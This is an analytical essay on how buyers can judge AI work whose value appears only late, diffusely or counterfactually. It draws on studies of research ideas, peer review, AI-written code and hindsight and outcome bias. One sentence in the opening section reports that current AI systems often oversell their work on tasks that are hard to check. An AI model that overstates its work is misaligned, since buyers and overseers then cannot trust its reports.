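# Judging AI work whose results are delayed, diffuse or counterfactual

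## Why more review cannot settle some tasks

Companies, governments and research groups now give AI systems work that they once gave to employees or consultants, such as writing software or recommending a strategy. The buyer, meaning the person or organisation that delegates the work, then has to judge whether it is good. Reading or testing the work is often enough, as when a program can be run against its tests. But the value of other work depends on consequences that appear long after the AI delivers it, so even a careful reading at delivery cannot settle whether the work is good.

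Suppose a payments company runs card approvals, fraud checks and payouts as one large program. Its 60 engineers all change the same code, and a fault in payouts can stop card approvals. The head of engineering asks an AI agent whether to split the program into services, which are smaller programs that teams can update independently and that exchange messages over a network. The next morning, the agent delivers a 40-page report recommending the split. The work would occupy many of the engineers for most of a year, and the network links would introduce new faults. The company would learn whether the split was worth it over about two years, from outages, hosting bills, the pace of new releases and the number of engineers who quit.

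An expert can check much of that report immediately, such as whether the agent misread how the parts of the program depend on each other or added up the hosting costs wrongly. These checks are worth doing, especially because current AI systems often oversell their work on tasks that a program cannot easily check, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. But reading the report for longer cannot reveal what outages will happen next year.

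The same problem arises outside software. A furniture retailer asks an AI for a memo on whether to open shops in Portugal. The relevant sales figures won't exist for three years, and they will never exist if the retailer stays out. A university laboratory asks which of two research directions to fund for five years. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on how AI models improve at research tasks, describes an argument common among researchers that even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time.

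### Effort and waiting

The phrase "hard to verify" can refer to review effort or feedback latency. Review effort is the time and skill people spend examining the work itself. Feedback latency is the time between delivery and when the buyer can observe the result they care about.

A long mathematical proof can take enormous effort to review, but its latency is zero because every step is on the page the day it arrives. Ten specialists can divide the work, and software can check each step if the proof is written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A forecast of how many passengers will use an airport in 2028 takes seconds to check once the count is published, but no amount of money can make the count available sooner. The payments report requires both extensive review and a long wait, which makes it easy to mistake one problem for the other and respond to a lack of evidence with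 another round of expert review.

Economists' models of delegation mostly concern effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for instance, treats checking as effort for the worker, in addition to the effort of doing the task, and examines how workers choose between ways of working when tasks vary in difficulty. A worker can choose to put in that effort today, but doing so doesn't remove the wait when a result takes two years to appear.

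There is an exact way to put the limit on review. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that no language model of any size can exceed a ceiling set by how much its input reveals about the right output. The proof rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing a piece of evidence can lose information about the world and can never add any. The theorem applies to reviewers as much as to models. Let $K$ be everything anyone can know at delivery, $L$ the later result and $V$ the reviewer's verdict. Since the reviewer works from $K$ alone,

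$$I(V;L) \le I(K;L),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

That ceiling can be low. Suppose half of all such splits pay off, and the best possible reading of the facts at delivery sorts companies into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of success and one with 30%. Before review, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. After perfect review, it is still 0.88 bits, so the ideal reviewer has resolved only 12% of the uncertainty and misjudges three cases in ten. More expert hours can bring a sloppy reviewer up to that standard, but no further. To do better, the company must enlarge $K$, perhaps through an experiment such as splitting off one minor service and watching it for a month, which adds its own delay.

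### Delay, diffuseness and counterfactual dependence

The result of splitting the payments company's single program is hard to judge partly because it is delayed. It is also diffuse, consisting of many small effects in different places, each hard to tell from noise. And it is counterfactual, because the value of splitting depends on what would have happened if the company had kept the single program. These obstacles tend to occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

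The airport forecast is hard to judge only because its result is delayed. Reviewers will eventually be able to check it against one published number, which does not depend on what the forecaster wrote.

To see the effect of diffuseness alone, imagine that an online bank has an AI rewrite 2,000 help articles and shows the new versions to a random half of its readers for a day (figures again illustrative). The other half are a comparison group, similar readers who see the old versions, and the bank uses them to estimate the counterfactual. Each version of each article gets 50 readers. Of those who read an old version, 10% then phone the bank, compared with 9% of those who read a new one. For a single article, that is about 5 calls against 4.5, and chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 3 calls, so nobody can tell whether any particular rewrite was good. The difference is clear in the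 total, 10,000 calls against 9,000, which the bank knows because one telephone system counted every call. The payments company has no such system. The effects there are spread across the incident log, the hosting invoices and the personnel files, and some, such as a feature that shipped a week earlier, are not recorded anywhere.

Judging a result can depend on a counterfactual even when the result is neither delayed nor diffuse. Suppose the buyer of an office building asks an AI what to bid, offers four million euros on its advice, and the seller accepts within a minute. The price is a single number, known immediately, but the buyer cannot learn from the contract whether the seller would have accepted three and a half million, however long they study it.

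### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Write $Y(1)$ for what the payments company will spend on running, repairing and changing its software over two years if it splits the program, and $Y(0)$ for what it will spend if it does not. The effect of the decision is

$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

The company can choose only one option, so it observes only one of the two terms. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose the company splits the program and spends 6 million euros. The split saved 2 million if keeping the single program would have cost 8 million, but wasted 1 million if keeping it would have cost 5 million. The company's accounts are identical in both cases. Waiting two years does not solve the problem, because the company will then observe $Y(1)$ but never $Y(0)$.

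The previous two years' spending is a poor proxy for $Y(0)$, because payment volumes and staff have changed since. Spending at similar companies that kept a single program is a better proxy, but it only gives an estimate of what such companies spend on average, and this company's own $Y(0)$ remains unobserved.

The furniture retailer can see only the result of the option it chooses, which biases its review toward cautious advice. If the AI recommends entering the market and the shops lose money, the loss is visible. If the AI recommends staying out and the retailer complies, no one can see the profit it gave up, so an adviser who always recommends caution will rarely look wrong.

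### Scoring a forecast once the facts are in

Where a result does become visible, the buyer has ground truth, an observed fact against which to score a judgment. For forecasts there is a well-tested way to do it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 which, for a yes-or-no event, is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say the agent puts 80% on the payments company having fewer than 12 hours of outages in the second year after a split. If that happens, the agent scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. If it does not, the agent scores $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

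The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe. Let that probability be $q$. The expected score for reporting $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

and its slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum lies exactly at $p=q$. For someone who believes 80%, honesty has an expected score of 0.16, a bold 100% has 0.20 and a timid 50% has 0.25. Plain distance, $|p-o|$, looks just as reasonable and fails this test. Under it the same forecaster expects 0.32 from honesty and 0.20 from claiming certainty, so it pays to exaggerate.

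A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, since a perfectly calibrated 80% forecast still scores 0.64 one time in five. Some claims can't be scored however many forecasts are collected, because the formula needs an observed outcome $o$. "Outages will stay under 12 hours after the split" will have one, but "Splitting will cost less than not splitting" will not, because it is a claim about $Y(1)-Y(0)$ and only one of those two values can be observed. An agent can therefore forecast every consequence of its recommended option almost perfectly and still have recommended the worse option.

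### How others have divided the territory

Published accounts of hard-to-verify work mostly sort tasks by how much work checking takes or how clear the standard is, and give little attention to delay. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task more verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. One of Wei's examples is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a population. Wei presents it alongside an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, without separating the two problems, though adding reviewers would speed up only the check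 of the essay.

The difference matters for Wei's remedy, which is to make checking easy by preparing an answer key, a thorough set of software tests or something similar in advance. The payments company can write tests for what its program must do today, but it can't write an answer key for which design will have proved cheaper in two years. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) likewise divides tasks by whether verification takes little effort, takes a lot or is subjective. In all its low-effort cases (running the tests, putting the proof through Lean, clicking the link), the evidence already exists.

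Accounts built around standards focus on whether people could recognise success at all. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as correct and fuzzy if they may reasonably differ. They single out fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, including steering a body of research. *Benchmarking Real Work* describes tasks as fuzzy either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but nobody can easily tell whether the work achieved it. The payments company mostly has the second problem, since no one there disputes that fewer outages and smaller bills are good. The laboratory is worse off because part of its choice is what Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) classes as conceptual research, which is evaluated mainly by people thinking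 about it. Carlsmith regards that as much weaker than the methods of ordinary experimental science.

A task can require judgment without having a late result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The task was open-ended, but the staff could judge the results without waiting years. The same article also separates the two properties when it describes training as harder where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm".

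*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a forecasting model that makes a similar distinction within research. "Transfer" is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale, which researchers learn by running the larger experiment. "Validity" is how well the measured gain matches real value, which they learn slowly from use in the world, if at all. The model assumes that AI judgment of validity improves at one-sixth the rate of AI judgment of transfer. Setting the two rates equal moves the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts from February 2029 to June 2027. The rates are assumptions, so the dates are weak evidence, but the twenty-month difference shows how heavily the forecast depends on this distinction.

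There is a good argument that people apply the label "unverifiable" too freely. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, released over three years, on reproducing a 2018 experiment, and graded each attempt against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. Once models produced partial solutions, the same requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones. This is a fair warning about tasks that are hard to review, but it does not apply to tasks whose results are delayed. The original experiment was available for comparison from the start, while the payments company needs records of outages that have not happened yet, which better models could not supply.

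### Later or never

Some work is hard to check only for now, and some may never be settled. Majumdar's taxonomy makes a similar division between gaps that more information could close, as when further tests settle a medical diagnosis, and gaps that nothing can close because the right answer depends on taste. The payments decision fits neither class neatly. Next year's outage count does not exist yet, and no one will ever be able to look up $Y(0)$, even though it is a sum of money rather than a matter of taste.

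Buyers usually discover large failures with an obvious cause. If they hire a bad head of technology, for example, the website sooner or later stops working. This answers many worries about delegated work, but buyers are much less likely to notice a problem when the website works and costs 15% more to run than it would have under another design. Even the errors that people do discover can take a long time to find. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Physicists could at least test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues add that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

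A single piece of work usually mixes both kinds of claim, so the useful unit to sort is the claim. The agent's report to the payments company might contain these, with illustrative figures:

| Claim in the agent's report | When the company can settle it |
|---|---|
| Payouts and card approvals share 31 database tables | At delivery, by reading the code |
| Hosting will cost at least 20% more in the first year after the split | After 12 months, from the invoices |
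| Outages in the second year will total less than 12 hours | After 24 months, from the incident log |
| Splitting will cost less over two years than keeping one program | Never by observation, only by estimate |
| The new design will be more elegant | Perhaps never, as engineers share no standard |

The head of engineering commissioned the report for its claim about relative cost, which is the only claim about money that no one will ever be able to check against an invoice. How firmly anyone can estimate that cost depends on what comparisons are available. The laboratory may have a better comparison than the company. If a rival group takes up the research direction the laboratory turned down, the laboratory will get at least a rough idea of what would have happened had it pursued that direction itself.

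## How well judgment at delivery predicts the later result

The laboratory choosing a research direction and the company choosing a software design both have to act on what an expert can see at delivery. Several groups have measured how well such judgments predict later results by following research ideas, papers and code after experts assessed them. The evidence is more direct for research than for software.

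### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) starts from an earlier study in which experts scored research ideas without knowing whether each came from a researcher or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI ideas scored higher.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from humans. Each researcher named preferred topics from a list of seven and then received a random idea within them, so nobody could pick a promising one. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and wrote up their experiments in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

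The table shows average scores out of 10. The correlations compare an idea's score before execution with its score afterwards, within each group.

| Score | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
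| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

It is tempting to conclude that the human ideas turned out better, but the study does not establish that. After execution, the human ideas led on effectiveness by 0.66 points, and with 43 ideas a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The difference in how far the two groups fell is much larger and is statistically significant (p = 0.003). Write $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the AI ideas' average effectiveness before and after execution, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the human ideas'. Then

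$$(A_0-A_1)-(H_0-H_1)=(A_0-H_0)+(H_1-A_1)=1.17+0.66=1.83.$$

The AI ideas' scores dropped more than the human ideas' scores, and the difference between the two drops equals the AI ideas' initial lead plus their final deficit. Nearly two-thirds of that difference is the initial lead, which was significant by itself. The well-supported finding is that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

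Si and colleagues also say the signal is clearer because subtracting an idea's earlier score removes lasting differences in quality between ideas. Their own correlations make this doubtful. If scores have variance $\sigma^2$ both before and after execution and correlate at $r$, the change in score has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $r$ exceeds 0.5. The correlations for effectiveness are 0.17 and 0.02, so subtraction probably added noise. The drops differ significantly because the gap between them is large.

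The human ideas' final lead is statistically significant on every main score except novelty if all 181 reviews count as separate observations. But each project had four or five reviewers, and reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether AI ideas in general are worse.

For a buyer choosing among AI proposals, the correlations matter most, because they show whether the proposals that experts preferred did better in the end. Mostly they did not. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting tended to turn out worse, though with only 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.32 is compatible with no true correlation. The sample is also too small to show that expert judgment is useless, since a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54 would fit the data on the effectiveness of AI ideas.

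The reviewers' comments help explain what went wrong. Before execution, many reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that the method would work, and some said so. After execution, almost all reviewers discussed the measured performance. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Some of those faults were visible from the start. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six AI ideas included human ratings of the model's output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the plan to use native speakers as raters had been a major reason for the high excitement score. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result. A more careful first review could have caught some of the problems, such as the missing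 dataset, but it could not have shown whether the methods worked.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness when they compared pairs of texts. In each pair, one text described the version of an idea that its authors had carried out, and the other was an untested rewrite. A judge working only from the final text rated the rewrite higher in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting the judge retrieve other documents did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been good ideas, but the judge had no results showing that they were.

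The study by Si and colleagues is narrow. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now several generations old, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the AI ideas' scores may not drop by the same amount with current systems or in other fields. The researchers also spent fewer hours on the AI ideas than on the human ones, 94 on average against 113, although reviewers rated the two groups' code and faithfulness to the original idea about equally. The later result was another expert score, given to a project of at most three months, and the study did not track whether other researchers went on to use the methods.

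When experiments are quick to run, buyers don't have to rely on first impressions for long. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* implements AI-generated ideas automatically and tests them on graphics processors. It used the results to guide its search, and within ten rounds it found training methods that beat standard baselines. This works for ideas a computer can test, but no such system could carry out the furniture retailer's three years of sales in Portugal.

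### Review scores and citations seven years later

Peer reviewers usually see a finished paper with its experiments, so they know much of what was missing at the idea stage, but they still have to guess whether the work will matter. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) tested how accurate these guesses are at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired in 2014.

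In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted 23.5% of papers at random, it would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers that the other accepted.

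Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

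"Good" is generous. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the higher-scored of two randomly chosen papers has the better outcome with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

With a correlation of 0.22, the higher-rated of two papers turns out to be the more cited 57% of the time, and with 0.05, 52% of the time. A laboratory that chose between two research directions as accurately as these reviewers judged rejected papers would do only slightly better than by tossing a coin. One of the papers they rejected later received more citations than all but two of those they accepted.

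The contrast between accepted and rejected papers may also be weaker than it looks. Accepted papers have similar scores because the committees chose them for high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if each point on the scale is just as informative. If scores varied half as much among accepted papers as among rejected ones, for example, the relationship that gives 0.22 among rejected papers would give about 0.11 among accepted ones. The measured 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so it is compatible with a true value of 0.11. Separately, Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of the rejected papers. If those were mostly low-scoring papers that nobody cited, reviewers were better at spotting weak work than 0.22 suggests.

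The reviewers gave two other scores. One was for potential impact, and the other was for the reviewer's confidence in their own review.

| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The committees agreed most on quality, which predicted citations least. A buyer who asks a second expert to confirm the first one's opinion may therefore learn little about the later result, because two experts can agree on something that has little to do with it. Cortes and Lawrence give an extreme example in which two committees both accept papers for the length of their reference lists, agree perfectly and still choose badly. Reviewers' confidence predicted citations best, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also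 attracts more readers.

Citations are a crude measure of value because they don't count use in industry and public policy. The reviewers' instructions also separated quality from impact, so a low correlation does not show that they failed at their task. A reviewer can correctly judge that a paper's proof is sound and its experiments are careful, even if the paper never has any influence. But a buyer who cares about influence can learn very little about it from the quality score of a respectable paper.

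### Code after it passes review

The software studies follow what happens to code after it has passed some check at delivery, such as a set of tests or a project's decision to merge it into the main version of the program. This gives an idea of what those checks let through, but the studies do not compare reviewers' predictions with outcomes.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI help is harder for the next developer to extend. In late 2024, developers produced 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. Then 75 new developers each received a random working solution and extended it without AI. Across both phases, 95% of participants were professionals.

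The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Test coverage, the share of the code that automatic tests run, was 70% in both groups. On CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to follow, the groups averaged 8.49 and 8.44.

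This is reassuring but weak evidence. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. Their result is compatible with AI-assisted code taking a fifth longer to extend. They randomised only the developers who inherited the code, while those who wrote it had worked with or without AI according to their preferences. Above all, the application had only about 2,500 lines, and the second developer started within weeks. The problems that worry the payments company build up when dozens of people change a large program for years.

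*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects for longer. It matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months. This estimates the effect of Cursor only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Their trends showed no sign of diverging before adoption, but nobody can check what would have happened afterwards without Cursor.

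The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Neither the number of commits (saved changes) nor the amount of duplicated code rose significantly over the whole period. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases persisted, although the paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 25%.

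Much of this came simply from the projects having more code. In another model that held program size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. Complexity seems to matter later, since He and colleagues estimate that doubling it cuts the lines a project adds the following month by about 65%. A reviewer looking at one change at a time could easily approve hundreds of small additions without noticing how much the whole program had grown. The study did not measure failures such as outages, and a warning does not necessarily lead to one.

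Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, came closer to measuring failures. They tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when and why each line was changed or deleted. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate for AI-written lines with the rate for human-written ones, was 1.11 for changes of any kind (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference. For corrections, mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed or deleted 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

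The gap in corrections opened within the first few weeks and then stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the faults that review misses are found fairly soon. Some were detectable as soon as projects merged the code. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner at that point, and it reported 1.51 times as many serious findings per line in AI contributions as in human ones. For every additional 10 percentage points of code merged without any review, projects also had to change their AI-written code roughly 6% more, relative to their human-written code. Review may have prevented some of that work, or careful teams may both review more and use AI better.

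How robust these differences are depends on how researchers measure them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways, varying choices such as whether each line or each contribution counts once. The data came from an earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), in which AI-written lines lasted longer than human ones in the same projects, but only when each contribution counted equally.

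For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the analysis choices changed the size of that advantage but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the direction of the result depended on those choices. If every line counts as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses show people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. After accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 do, no more than when Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels at random.

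They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Again they found no overall difference, but whether AI code needed more corrections depended on how they identified bug fixes. Xia and Miller's own method had agreed closely with a human reader on 100 changes, so their result may still hold for their projects. A study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, also gives that result some support. In that study, AI contributions had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days.

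Even a firm answer about how long code lasts would be hard to interpret, because people rewrite good code when needs change and leave bad code alone when they are afraid to touch it.

These studies support checking AI-written code at delivery for failed tests and known security weaknesses. They also suggest that ordinary review misses somewhat more bugs in AI-written code than in human code, and that many of these bugs appear within weeks. They show much less about the cost of owning a program for years, since none follows code for two years after delivery.

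None of them tests advice about how to design a system, either. The payments company's 40-page report is in some ways closer to the research proposals that Si and colleagues studied than to merged code, because nobody has yet carried out the plan it recommends. An experienced engineer can confirm that payouts and card approvals share 31 database tables. If the same engineer is also convinced by the case for splitting the program, the head of engineering should ask how much of that opinion depends on assuming the split will go well.

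## Setting up predictions, baselines and comparison groups before work starts

The head of engineering cannot know when the agent delivers its report whether the split will go well, but can decide in advance how the company will judge it. Before the agent begins, the company can decide what it wants and collect its current figures. It can add the agent's forecasts when the report arrives, then close the record before any engineer starts on the split.

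The record begins with the outcome that would count as serving the buyer. Even if the split had no effect, a company that tracks outages, hosting bills, releases and resignations will nearly always find something that improved. If each measure is independently as likely to get better as worse, at least one will get better 94% of the time. Naming one measure in advance, or fixing how many euros an hour of outage is worth, stops people from choosing a flattering figure later.

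The next decision is when to review the results. Reviewing too early can make a good investment look bad, because the costs often arrive before the benefits. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that industrial AI lowered productivity and profitability at first and brought gains only later. A split program is likely to follow the same pattern, since the engineers do the work in the first year and the company hopes for fewer outages in the second. Leaving the date open is no better, because supporters of the split can always ask for another year.

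The company then measures its baseline, preferably over several years. Companies tend to order big changes after a bad spell, and bad spells often end on their own. Suppose total outage hours correlate at 0.4 from one year to the next, and last year's total was 10 hours above the long-run average. The best guess for next year is only 4 hours above average, so a company that used last year alone as its baseline would credit the split with a 6-hour improvement that was likely anyway.

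When the agent delivers its report, the company records the agent's probabilities and reasons. It can score the probabilities with the Brier formula and use the reasons to check whether an accurate forecast was lucky. For example, the agent might predict the number of outages correctly, but outages might have fallen because a large customer left and traffic halved, not for the reason the agent gave.

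The rejected option also needs an entry, in the best form anyone proposed. Otherwise people will later compare the split with doing nothing, when the real alternative was to keep the single program and repair its worst parts. Finally, the company names the people who will assess the result. With illustrative figures, the whole record might look like this:

| Entry | What the payments company writes |
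|---|---|
| Deciding outcome | Total cost over 24 months: the split itself, hosting, repairs and changes, plus €50,000 for each hour of outage |
| Review date | 24 months after the split begins; a check at month 12 can stop the work but cannot declare it a success |
| Baseline, past two years | €6.8 million on the same measure, including 38 hours of outages |
| Agent's forecasts for the split | Hosting at least 20% higher in the first year: 90%. Under 12 hours of outages in the second year: 80%. Total cost: about €6.2 million |
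| Agent's main reasons | Faults in payouts will no longer stop card approvals; teams will release updates without waiting for each other |
| Rejected option | Keep one program and have six engineers untangle its shared database tables. Agent's forecast of total cost: about €7.1 million |
| Assessors | The finance director and an outside engineer, neither of whom commissioned or built the split |

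The €7.1 million will always be only a forecast, but writing it down prevents people from revising it once they know how the split went.

### How people misremember what they expected

People do revise their expectations, usually without noticing. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in three experiments in 1975 (reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003). Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of the four had false information.

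Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who weren't told the outcome. Across four events and several groups of students, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

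In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. A third group had to guess the answers of students who had not seen the ending, and overshot by 8.7 points. So telling the finance director to forget how the split turned out may not reduce this bias much.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they had read of a British victory, and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha one. The payments company should expect similar shifts. If the split goes badly, readers will see a warning on page 31 of the agent's report as its most important sentence.

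Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall those probabilities. For events they believed had happened, 67% of the students tested after two weeks mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Among those tested after three to six months, the figure was 84%, although the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. On Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted line, a student who had given such an event 20% typically remembered about 61%. For events students believed had not happened, the bias was weak and could have been chance.

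Replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One succeeded in 2021, finding a bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. The other two failed, including *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, which repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias*, a 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

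There is also evidence that people can correct for hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew what had happened first rated the actual outcome 59% likely on average. When they were then asked to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome, they rated it 49% likely, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

The finding about memory matters most for keeping a written record of predictions, and it has newer support. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the opposite of the classic result, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. A company that wrote down "80%" does not have to rely on anyone's memory of the number, whether or not it comes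 to see its outages as inevitable.

### When a good decision turns out badly

Seeing the original forecast does not ensure that people judge a decision fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

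Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both equally in the rest. In further experiments with gambles, people also thought better of a choice if the rejected option would have turned out badly. Judging the quality of a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known is called outcome bias.

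Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so some repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) fixed both problems by showing 692 people online one version of the bypass case each. The bias was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the doctor or the patient decided. Even people who said the outcome should not count showed a bias of 0.64, though with a wide interval (0.21 to 1.08). Experience does not seem to remove the bias, since PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports the same tendency in pilots judging past decisions. Outcome bias therefore has firmer recent support than the version of hindsight bias in Fischhoff's second experiment.

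Results should sometimes affect the company's opinion of the agent. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide them. An AI agent may have read thousands of files that its report never mentions. Suppose half of all agents are careful and half are careless, and that their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time for careful agents and 60% of the time for careless ones. One failed forecast should raise the company's probability that its agent is careless from 50% to 67%, and one success should lower it to 43%, so a single result is far from enough to settle whether the agent is careless.

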